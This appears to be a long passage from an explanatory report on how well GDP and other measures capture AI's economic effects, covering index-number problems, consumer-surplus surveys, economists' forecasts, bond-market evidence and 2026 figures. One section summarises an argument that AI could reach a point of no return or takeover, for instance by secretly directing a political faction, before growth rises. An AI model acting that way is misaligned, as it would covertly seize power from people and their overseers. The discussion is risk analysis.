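A growth model's prediction that everyone will be several times richer relies on combining all the economy's goods and services into a single number, as real GDP does in official statistics. There is more than one way to combine things as different as haircuts and computer chips, and the choice of method matters most when some things become much cheaper than others.

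### Chain-weighting

Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, uses an example with apples and brass. At first each costs $1 a unit, and people buy three units of each. Then someone finds a much better way to make brass. The price of brass falls to 10 cents a unit and people buy 15 units, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same.

| Prices used | Output before | Output after | Growth |
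|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | $6.00 | $18.00 | 3 times |
| New prices | $3.30 | $4.50 | 1.36 times |

Both answers are valid, because the extra brass would have been very expensive at the old prices but is cheap at the new ones.

US statisticians used to pick one base year and value every year's output at that year's prices. They switched to chain-weighting in 1996, largely because computer prices had fallen so far that the growth rate depended on which base year they chose. They now compare each period only with the one before it, take an average of the answers at old and new prices, and multiply the results together into a long chain. For apples and brass, this gives growth of about 2 times. When changes are small, the method comes down to a simple rule:

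growth of real GDP = sum over all goods of (share of current spending × growth in quantity)

A good that accounts for 20% of spending and grows by 10% therefore adds two percentage points to growth. Brass started at half of all spending and ended at a third, because its price fell by a larger factor than the quantity sold rose. If that continued, its share would approach zero, and even a doubling of brass production would hardly affect GDP. But a good's share doesn't always shrink when it gets cheaper. If people had bought ten times as much brass when its price fell tenfold, it would still account for half of spending.

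Wentworth concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. He therefore thinks smooth growth in the past is almost no evidence about whether AI progress will be smooth. His argument works best when GDP for every year is calculated at recent prices, because a good that is cheap today then has little weight even in the years when it was expensive. Chain-weighting counts the early growth of computers at the prices of the time, and that growth stays in the total. He thinks the lesson is similar over long periods, which seems right for goods whose share of spending eventually collapses, though GDP may grow quickly for some years before that happens.

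Several replies to Wentworth's post defend the official weights. They argue that prices reflect what one more unit of something is worth to its buyers, so GDP growth reasonably measures small improvements in living standards. An extra transistor might have helped to plan a moon mission in 1960, but today it might make a video slightly sharper, while people still need houses. Wentworth largely accepts this, but his question was about technology rather than its value to consumers. A technical revolution in something people already have plenty of may not make them much better off, in which case it should have little weight in GDP.

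### Two goods and full automation

*The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Philip Trammell, 2025) gives a more surprising example, in which machines take over all production and GDP growth still ends up at an ordinary rate.

Everybody in the example has the same tastes, which this formula describes:

utility = ln(quantity of good 1) + quantity of good 2

Each doubling of good 1 adds 0.69 to utility, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Each unit of good 2 adds 1, however many people already have. If the two goods cost the same, people who have one unit of good 1 will spend any extra money on good 2.

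1. At first only good 1 exists. Production grows by 2% a year until each person has one unit.
2. A technical advance then automates everything and also makes good 2 possible. The two goods cost the same, and the economy's capacity grows at 30% a year, compounded continuously, for 14 years. By then it is 67 times as large. People still consume one unit of good 1, and now have 66 units of good 2.
3. From then on, the economy gets twice as good at making good 1 every year but no better at making good 2. Each time the price of good 1 halves, people buy twice as much of it, so it always takes 1/67 of their spending.

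Growth in the third stage is (1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%), or about 1.5% a year. (The official US method, which also uses end-of-year prices, would make it about 1.1%.)

The result looks stranger next to a world in which nobody ever invents good 2:

| | Good 2 never invented | Good 2 invented |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP in year 14 (start = 1) | 67 | 67 |
| Growth after year 14 | 100% a year | 1.5% a year |
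| Real GDP in year 24 | about 68,600 | 78 |
| Utility in year 24 | 11 | 73 |

By year 24, GDP is almost 900 times higher in the world without good 2, yet everyone would rather live in the other one.

In the example, GDP first grows 67-fold in 14 years, so it would be obvious that something big had happened. The example shows that growth can then return to normal while technology keeps advancing rapidly.

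Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives another example with no boom. An economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by only 1% a year. People can get only so much pleasure from either, so as food becomes abundant they spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. They are still better off than they would have been with food alone.

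If the string quartets later disappeared, GDP would fall further. People would then have as much food as in a world that never had music, but their GDP would be lower. Real GDP therefore depends on an economy's history as well as its current output. This is presumably why Trammell told Epoch AI, a research group, that "real GDP is not a quantity".

Something like this has already happened to books. Anyone with an internet connection can have unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) bases a theory of growth on a similar idea. It uses the arrival of a constant number of new goods each year to explain why measured growth has been so steady.

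Trammell thinks GDP has some use. Life is nearly always better in countries with higher GDP, and in later, richer decades in the same country. But he argues that we can't use these comparisons to judge which of two possible futures is better, because the futures may contain different goods.

### Is this just Baumol's cost disease?

Baumol's cost disease also shifts spending towards slow-growing industries, but in the usual version people still have to do some essential work. In Trammell's example, machines make everything, and the slow growth comes from a new product.

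Jess Riedel, commenting on Trammell's post, argued that this is still basically the Baumol effect. If good 2 had always existed but nobody wanted it until they had enough of good 1, growth would slow in the same way, with no invention or automation. The result comes from people's tastes, so Riedel thinks the past remains a good guide to how automation affects growth. He also asked what product would be impossible to make, even in small amounts, without full automation, and could think only of handmade paintings of the automated economy.

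Riedel seems right that the mechanism is basically Baumol's, and Trammell agreed. But Trammell also expects full automation to change which products people invent, as well as how fast they make the old ones. His practical point still holds, because even if machines can do every job, someone who predicts permanently explosive GDP growth also has to assume that people won't shift their spending to new things that improve slowly.

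We can only guess how likely that is. In 2025 Trammell said he would be surprised if the effect outweighed the direct boost from automation. In 2026 he gave a 50% chance that growth would never exceed about ten times its present rate, mostly because some good in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or "the human touch", might hold GDP down. Ten times the present rate would still be 20 or 30% a year, so this isn't a forecast of ordinary growth.

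Trammell and Wentworth disagree about what to use instead of GDP. Wentworth suggests valuing future output at today's prices to show how strange the future would look to us, just as a smartphone would have looked like a fortune in electronics in 1960. Trammell replies that if someone invented a cheap way to make caviar and a car that ran on it, output at today's prices would soar, although the world would look much the same. His objection is convincing because valuing output at old prices gives enormous weight to whatever has become cheap, even if people have found only trivial uses for most of it.

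### Could AI take power before it raises output?

Even if output were measured perfectly, its growth might speed up too late to give useful warning. AI forecasters often use world GDP to date transformative AI's arrival or describe its pace. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, for example, calls AI's takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that the most important date is instead the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks there is a good chance that it would come before growth speeds up.

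AI could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. To replace ordinary workers, AI has to cost less than they do, and firms need years to design products and build factories. But an AI that secretly directed a political faction might be worth $1 million a day. Governments could also keep their best AI to themselves during a cold war, so it never reached the wider economy.

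Kokotajlo finds a precedent in European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison.

One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so growth should speed up at least a little before any catastrophe. Kokotajlo answers that AI might have to automate something like 30% of human tasks before world growth rose noticeably, and by then it might also be capable of a takeover. This doesn't show that a takeover would come before faster growth, but he claims only that the order is uncertain, which is hard to dispute. In a milder example, the weaknesses that AI found in widely used cryptography in 2026 alarmed governments immediately but had almost nothing to do with economic output.

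Economic evidence can still be useful even if Kokotajlo's argument is right. If people had found hardly any profitable uses for AI, that would be a reason to doubt it was close to taking over anything. He agrees that the market value of leading AI projects would be a better early sign than GDP.

### What is a free chatbot worth?

GDP also measures free services poorly. Statisticians value most things at their price, so a free chatbot adds little to GDP directly, however much its users like it. Economists call the users' gain consumer surplus, the difference between the most people would pay for something and what they do pay.

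*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023), where the B stands for benefits, uses choice experiments to measure consumer surplus, the value people get from a good beyond what they pay for it. The researchers offer people different amounts of money to give up Facebook for a month, and participants know they may really lose access, so they have a reason to answer honestly. Counting the surplus from Facebook would add 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth. The higher figure comes to 1.54 points between 2003 and 2017, according to Axios' *The global push to reinvent GDP* (2019). Counting improvements in smartphones would add about 0.63 points a year.

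For generative AI, Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated a US surplus of $97 billion in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in revenue for four of the main providers, in an article that Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, then surveyed American users in July 2025 and March 2026. Each person saw one offer, between $1 and $500, to give up all AI tools for a month. From the share who accepted each amount, the researchers calculated that the average user in March would have needed $124.50:

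$124.50 × 115 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

The figure was $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's online tracker, *What is generative AI worth?*, put it at $183 billion by July 2026. All the growth after March came from new users, since the average valuation fell slightly.

Users' valuations varied widely. Half would have given up AI for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. The researchers capped each valuation at $500, so the true total could be higher. It could also be lower, because these offers were hypothetical, unlike the ones for Facebook. Almost half the users also used AI for work. If it helps them produce more, GDP already includes some of the benefit, and adding the whole surplus to GDP would count that part twice.

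Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the surplus grew by $67 billion in a year, or about 0.2% of a $30 trillion economy. Counting that increase in GDP would raise growth by about 0.2 percentage points, which is more than some economists expect AI to add but far from explosive growth.

These surveys can't solve the problem in Trammell's two-good example. Good 2 first appears at a price people are only just willing to pay, so a survey at that moment would find no surplus from it.

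### Syverson's test

US productivity growth slowed after 2004, just as smartphones and social media were spreading. Economists have considered whether productivity kept growing as fast as before and the statistics missed it because many digital services were free. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that without the slowdown GDP would have been about $3 trillion higher, or $9,200 per person. For mismeasurement to explain the whole slowdown, the statistics would have to be missing that much output.

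Syverson tested the idea in four ways:

- **Other countries.** Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown had nothing to do with how much digital technology they used or produced.
- **Consumer surplus.** The largest estimate of the surplus from the internet was less than a third of the missing $3 trillion.
- **Digital industries.** To account for even a modest part of the gap, the industries that made and ran digital technology would have needed to grow several times as fast as the statistics showed.
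- **Incomes.** If firms were paying workers to make things that they then gave away, national income should have been higher than national output. It was, but the difference appeared before the slowdown and came from unusually high profits rather than wages.

Syverson's conclusion is still fairly safe for that period, despite the later smartphone estimate. An extra 0.63 points a year would be about two-fifths of the 1.5-point slowdown, but this is an upper limit on what smartphones explain. Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it got worse, and statisticians had also missed new and free goods before 2004, including email and web search. The evidence from other countries supports Syverson's conclusion too.

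He didn't rule out that statistics could miss a larger gain. But the value of free benefits would have to rise by $1.5 trillion every year to hide five percentage points of extra growth in a $30 trillion economy. That is more than twenty times the latest yearly increase in the estimated surplus from generative AI.

### How much can GDP hide?

GDP misses the most when people spend little on something both before and after it changes. Every child could get an excellent free tutor, millions of people could come to confide mainly in chatbots, or an intelligence agency could learn to read a rival's messages, and the growth rate might barely move.

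A revolution is much more likely to show up in GDP growth if it affects something that starts with a large share of spending. In the earlier example of factories and care, a tenfold improvement in factory work raised total output by 82%, and only the later improvements had little effect. A good has to become abundant before its share of spending shrinks, and GDP normally rises as it becomes abundant. If AI took over most paid work within ten years, growth could stay ordinary only if something held output back at the same time, such as a rapid shift to new goods that improved slowly. Trammell shows that such a shift is possible, but there is no sign yet that it would be large enough.

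### What else could economists measure?

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure living standards from what people will pay to stay alive. Some workers accept lower wages for safer jobs, and economists use this to calculate the value of a statistical life, which was $13.7 million in recent US government figures. Someone whose life has improved has more to lose by dying, so this value should reflect new goods, better health and even freedom. It also rises when money itself matters less to people, which the formula corrects for:

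growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + rate of impatience − interest rate

By this measure, Americans' lifetime utility has risen five- to sevenfold since 1940, while a standard calculation based on consumption shows it only doubling. But the same method estimates that utility fell by 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024, which is hard to believe because those decades brought the personal computer and the internet. The results are also very sensitive to the interest rate, since changing it by one percentage point changes the estimated growth of utility by one point. Trammell and Jones call their work preliminary, and it isn't yet precise enough to detect the effects of AI.

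Other measures are less ambitious, but each could show something that GDP misses:

| Measure | A change it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Machines doing far more work | Better chips can do more with the same power |
| Task prices, such as the cost of a translated contract | AI getting cheaper, however little people spend on it | A task can become free without mattering much |
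| Wages by occupation | AI replacing or helping particular workers | Recessions and migration also affect wages |
| Labour share | Income moving from workers to the owners of machines | It could rise if the remaining human work became expensive |
| Time use | More time with free services, or less with other people | Hours don't show whether people benefited |
| Health | Longer lives and less illness | New treatments can take decades to affect death rates |

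Health could even improve while GDP fell. One reply to Wentworth describes a hypothetical, very cheap pill that would give everyone 30 more healthy years. Hospitals would lose most of their patients and millions of people would lose their jobs, so the pill's effect on the economy might at first look like a recession.

Task prices and wages could change well before total output does, and they are most useful together. If the price of translation collapses and translators' pay falls too, AI is probably replacing them. If their pay rises instead, AI is more likely making each translator more productive, and demand for translation is keeping up.

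## What do economists forecast, and are the forecasts consistent?

Estimates from models of AI and growth range from a negligible effect to infinite growth, depending on the assumptions. Few economists fully believe any one model, so it is useful to ask them what they expect overall. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey so far.

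In earlier Clark Center polls of leading US economists, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. In a 2023 poll of European economists, 64% chose the answer that AI would raise world growth to 4 to 6% a year, but many of them commented that they expected a smaller rise.

Karger and colleagues collected numerical forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. Their survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

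### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents gave a probability to each of three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that would take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people do, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
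- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, it outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory.

In the scenarios, AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. But the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how much people use it, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay its use.

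On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% probability, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. AI experts gave nearly the same answers, with 16.1% for rapid progress. Respondents then forecast the US economy twice, once taking everything into account and once assuming a particular scenario. The table shows the median answers.

| Group | GDP growth 2025–29: overall | With rapid AI | GDP growth 2045–49: overall | With rapid AI | Participation in 2050 with rapid AI |
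|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

US growth averaged 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025, so the overall forecasts are close to recent growth. Even with rapid AI, the economists' forecast of 3.5% is below the average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973. No group's median forecast was close to the 30% a year that some definitions of transformative AI require.

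The economists expect a larger change in work. If AI progress is rapid, they expect labour-force participation to fall from about 62% now to 55% by 2050. If it is slow, they expect a fall to 59%, mostly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues therefore attribute roughly half of the seven-point fall in the rapid scenario, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

The median forecasts are very uncertain. If AI advances rapidly, the economists' typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s is 1% to 7% a year. AI experts disagreed more among themselves, and at least a quarter of them gave 10% or more as their central forecast.

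Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121 participants. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more European than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The researchers adjusted the results for experience and continent, but they couldn't adjust for the possibility that economists with unusual views on AI were more willing to spend eight hours answering questions about it.

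### Can machines surpass people while growth stays at 3.5%?

The economist Tom Cunningham argues that it is hard to expect human-level AI soon and also expect modest growth. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 published forecasts, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. The two largest, 18 and 30 points, come from models in which AI goes on to automate all or nearly all work. Most of the small ones use the task-based method and assume AI close to today's. (Even the 30 comes with a caveat, since Ege Erdil, the lead author of the GATE model that produced it, said he doesn't personally expect such growth in the US over the next ten years.)

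The survey is a good test of Cunningham's argument because it asked economists to assume very capable AI. Their overall forecast follows from their scenario forecasts. They expect growth in 2025–29 of 2.0% with slow AI, 2.6% with moderate AI and 3.3% with rapid AI, which averages 2.5% when weighted by each scenario's probability.

But a median forecast may not show that someone thinks explosive growth is possible. Someone who gave 30% growth a one-in-seven chance, and otherwise expected growth to continue at its usual rate, would still put the median near 2.5%. So the forecasts that assume rapid AI progress are more informative.

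The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that AI would be slow to raise productivity. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers had all taken decades to do so. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, an ageing population, falling immigration and the years needed to build power stations, chip factories and data centres. Some worried that rapid AI progress could reduce output through social unrest, mass withdrawal from work or a catastrophe.

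Small cost shares can't explain the 3.5% figure, because workers receive more than half of national income and the rapid scenario covers most of their work. A small saving on each task could explain it for a while, since the scenario assumes only that AI costs no more than a person. But the price of AI work has recently been falling by nearly 90% a year, according to the Bank of Canada's figures, so the saving would probably not stay small for long.

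That leaves delay and bottlenecks, and a rough calculation shows how strong they would have to be. If growth starts at 3.3% and rises gradually to 3.5%, the economy in 2050 will be about 40% larger than at the 2.0% growth that economists expect with slow AI. The ceiling formula for bottlenecks gives the share of human work that AI would have to take over, at almost no cost, to produce that 40%. As before, a lower σ means tighter bottlenecks, and human work accounts for 67% of costs.

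| σ | Share of human work AI does by 2050 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 82% |
| 0.2 | Even 100% is not enough |

If σ is 0.5, the economists' forecast holds only if people still do more than half of today's work twenty years after machines surpassed them at most tasks. If σ is 0.3, firms could hand four-fifths of the work to machines, and the remaining fifth would hold the economy back. If σ is 0.2, bottlenecks are so severe that 3.5% is too optimistic.

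Some of the economists' other answers suggest they expected delays. Even if AI progresses rapidly, they expect generative AI to assist with only 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050, and assisting with work is much less than taking it over.

However, the calculation leaves out several things that would raise growth. People who lost their jobs could move into the work that remained, firms could invest their extra profits in more machines, and research would speed up. Faster research seems the hardest to reconcile with 3.5%. In the rapid scenario AI does years of research in months or days, so an economist who forecasts 3.5% has to believe that most of the resulting discoveries would take decades to reach the economy or would add little to it. New drugs may take that long because they need clinical trials, but it is less obvious that better software, materials or factory designs would.

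The timing of the growth is also a little odd. The economists expect GDP to grow 3.3% a year in 2025–29, before the rapid scenario has fully arrived, and only 3.5% a year twenty years later. If delay were the main obstacle, growth should start low and pick up as firms reorganised. A shrinking workforce explains part of why GDP growth rises so little. The economists expect labour productivity growth to rise from 3.2% to 4.0% a year, but GDP grows more slowly than productivity when total hours worked fall.

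The forecasts for 2025–29 don't fit together as well. GDP growth of 3.3% and productivity growth of 3.2% imply that total hours rise slightly. But the economists also expect rapid AI to cut participation from 62.6% to 59.1% in five years, a fall of 1.1% a year. To offset that, the adult population or hours per worker would have to grow by about 1.2% a year, which is unlikely if immigration is falling. These are medians of answers to separate questions, so each economist's own answers may be more consistent.

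Another possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. The survey prominently displayed charts of past growth beside each question, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the answers. Repeating the survey with the charts hidden from half of the respondents would help test this.

According to a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. This is a strong argument if AI resembles earlier technologies, but it is weaker for the rapid scenario, because no earlier economy had machines that surpassed people at most tasks.

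A forecast of 3.5% is consistent with rapid AI only if adoption is slow or bottlenecks are severe for at least two decades. Economists who accept the scenario should be able to say which they expect and why faster research wouldn't overcome it.

### How ordinary growth can include an effect of AI

The economists could expect AI to raise growth noticeably and still forecast 2.5% overall, because growth would probably have slowed without it. If ageing cuts annual growth in hours worked by half a percentage point and AI raises growth in output per hour by the same amount, GDP grows at its old rate, and a chart of GDP shows neither change.

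Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect US growth of about 2.0% a year in the late 2020s and 1.7% or less in the late 2040s. The economists' forecast of 2.5% is 0.5 percentage points higher for the late 2020s and at least 0.8 points higher for the late 2040s. An extra 0.8 points a year for 25 years would make the economy about 22% larger than it would otherwise be.

AI may not account for all of that gap. The economists could be more optimistic than official forecasters for other reasons, and the official forecasts may already include some growth from AI. (The White House budget office is more optimistic than either, at 2.8%.) A safer comparison is between the economists' overall forecast and their own forecast for slow AI, which differ by 0.5 points in both periods. That is about seven times Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect and a little less than Aghion and Bunel's.

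Their forecasts of TFP growth follow a similar pattern. The economists expect 1.2% a year in the late 2020s and 1.5% in the late 2040s, while the Congressional Budget Office expects 0.8% and 1.1%. The gap of 0.4 percentage points is smaller than the jump of about 0.65 points during the computer boom of the late 1990s. The economists seem to expect AI to have a substantial effect, comparable to that of computers but lasting longer, and they expect other trends to hide much of it.

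This makes their view harder to test. Growth of 2.5% in 2029 could result from AI adding half a point in an ageing economy, or from AI adding nothing while something unrelated raised growth. Output per hour would be a better guide than GDP, because ageing and lower immigration reduce the number of workers more directly than they reduce what each worker produces.

### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

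Cunningham thinks economists disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and that, given the same AI, they would mostly agree about its economic effects. Karger and colleagues tested this and reached the opposite conclusion.

They combined all the economists' forecasts into one wide distribution of possible growth rates and then divided the variance (a measure of its spread) among four sources:

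| Source of the spread in GDP growth | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth, given AI's progress | 79% | 75% |
| Disagreement about growth, given AI's progress | 16% | 19% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI's progress | 5% | 5% |
| Disagreement about AI's progress | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts arises because individual economists are very unsure of their own forecasts. Economists also disagree with one another, and their disagreement about AI's economic effects matters more than fifty times as much as their disagreement about AI itself.

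The method could have produced results that supported Cunningham. Karger and colleagues give an invented example in which one forecaster gives rapid AI a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Both expect about 2% growth without rapid AI. Disagreement about AI's progress then accounts for 11% of the spread, and disagreement about its effects for only 3%.

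The economists disagree about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to GDP growth, so its probability has little effect on their growth forecasts. If one economist gives rapid progress a 5% chance and another gives it 30%, their forecasts differ by about a quarter of a point.

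The result therefore depends partly on who answered. If the sample had included many people who expect 20 or 30% growth from very capable AI, the probability of such AI would have mattered much more. Cunningham's collection includes models with growth that high, and much of the gap between them and the small forecasts comes from different assumptions about how far AI will improve.

Still, the survey is good evidence against the stronger version of his claim. Telling economists to assume rapid AI raised their median growth forecast for the late 2040s only from 2.5% to 3.5%. If they expected modest growth mainly because they expected modest AI, that assumption should have moved their forecasts much closer to those of the explosive-growth models.

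Respondents may have imagined different kinds of AI when they read the same scenario. The most common departure from the description was to assume faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robots. With AI like that, physical work would remain a bottleneck, and a forecast of 3.5% would be easier to defend. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics could therefore come from different assumptions about robots.

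### What do bond markets expect?

Investors also make forecasts, and lose money when they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon.

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save, and some reason to borrow and spend now. Lenders then have to offer savers more, which raises interest rates. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Standard theory gives a simple formula for the case without extinction:

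real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption

Here θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With θ at 1, impatience at 1% a year and growth at 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30%, the rate rises to 31%.

Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, to test the link between growth and interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, growth tended to be faster in the 10 to 20 years after real interest rates were higher. They concede that this is only a correlation and that the data points overlap, but they found similar results using inflation forecasts from 89 countries.

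Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when Chow and colleagues first published the argument online, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong about it.

The test is much better at ruling out confidence than at ruling out a modest probability. Suppose everyone knows that growth might jump from 2% to 30% in twenty years' time. With the numbers above, a 30-year inflation-linked bond would pay roughly this:

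| Probability that growth jumps | Yearly real interest rate on the bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 14% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

The rate rises slowly at first because the bond is still valuable in the more likely, ordinary future. A 14% chance of extinction would have almost the same effect as a 14% chance of explosive growth. Government debt or a change in central-bank policy could easily move rates by half a point, so low rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth but weak evidence that they have dismissed it. The test is even less useful for growth of 3.5%, which is far below the 30% in Chow and colleagues' definition of transformative AI.

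More recent work looks at changes in interest rates rather than their level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 major AI releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term rates fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks, although they should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect much faster growth. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the speed of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. In an earlier article about releases in 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi put the typical fall at more than a tenth of a percentage point.

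The blog post *市場は転換的なAIを信じているのか?* (himaginary, 2025) quotes their 2025 conclusion, which gives three possible reasons for the falls. Investors may have expected slower growth in consumption, become less certain about the future, or thought that extreme outcomes, "doom" or "bliss", had become less likely. It would be strange if impressive new models made investors expect less growth, so greater uncertainty seems the most natural explanation. People who are unsure of keeping their jobs have a reason to save more, and government bonds are a safe place to put the money.

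Other writers also doubt that the falls show pessimism about AI. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether markets have lowered their growth expectations. The investment firm PIMCO suggests in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that AI could lower interest rates for some years, even if it raised long-run growth, by encouraging people to save as a precaution and improving the outlook for public finances.

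According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), New York University economist Caleb Maresca has built a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. By contrast, in the model in Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), interest rates rise before the technology arrives because households expect their share of AI labour to depend on their wealth when it does.

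If reasonable models disagree about whether expecting transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates, then rates can't show whether investors expect it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that "economic growth" can take different forms. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, they might save for them instead of spending now. Chow and colleagues consider models with new goods and think their argument still holds. The falls in rates around AI releases suggest that investors take AI seriously, but don't show how much growth they expect from it.

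### How good have AI forecasts been?

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast was bolder than most but still too low on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

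Karger and colleagues' scenarios may also be too cautious. In their slow-progress scenario, AI can do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs in 2030. If the trend the Federal Reserve reported has continued, the best models reached a 50% success rate on day-long software tasks around the end of 2026. The two standards differ slightly, because the survey also required AI to be as cheap and reliable as a person, and because slow progress covers robots and research too. But this result would still make a 39% probability of slow progress look high.

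Expectations of rapid progress may already have been rising during the survey. Economists on a separate panel, which answered many of the same questions in February 2026, gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. The two groups were made up of different people, so the timing may not explain the difference. Their growth forecasts were much the same.

Todd's scores mostly concern what AI can do and how much money it makes, so they are only indirect evidence about GDP. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. The forecast was clearly too low, but $100 billion is only about 0.3% of a $30 trillion economy, so someone could be wrong about AI revenue by a factor of two and still forecast GDP growth accurately.

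If faster AI progress led the economists to raise their probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, and they changed nothing else, their growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise only from about 2.5% to 3.0%. To forecast much higher growth, they would also have to change their view of how very capable AI would affect the economy. Todd's scores don't cover that question, and the survey's first five-year growth forecasts can't be checked until the 2029 figures are available.

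## What do the economic figures of 2026 show?

American economic figures for 2026 show enormous spending on AI data centres, but any effect of AI on productivity or total employment is much harder to find.

In a November paper reviewing the evidence, Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found a surge in data-centre investment, higher prices for memory chips, and fast adoption of AI by firms, most of which still use it lightly. The effects on jobs and productivity looked small. They think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually, and that most of the labour-market change is still to come. But they did most of the analysis in June, before the economy's strong third quarter.

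The latest official figures are these:

| Measure | Latest figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth, third quarter (annual rate) | 4.3% | 2.2% in the second quarter |
| Growth in output per hour over the past year | 2.4% | 2.2% a year since 1947 |
| Employees' share of national income, third quarter | 49.6% | No full year below 50% since records began in 1929 |
| Change in the number of jobs, November | −6,000 | Analysts expected +90,000 |
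| Unemployment rate, November | 4.0% | 4.1% in October |

### A building boom with imported parts

The GDP figure comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). It is an annual rate, so the economy grew by about 1.1% in three months. Quarterly growth varies a lot, and was only 0.2% at the end of 2025. The bureau's first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. According to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), the upward revision came from consumer spending and from business investment, which the AI build-out was driving.

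Investment in AI can raise GDP long before AI makes anyone more productive. When a company builds a data centre, the construction work counts towards GDP straight away, and it adds the same amount whether the finished building stands empty or makes hospitals more efficient.

Much of the equipment comes from abroad, however, and GDP includes only what a country produces itself:

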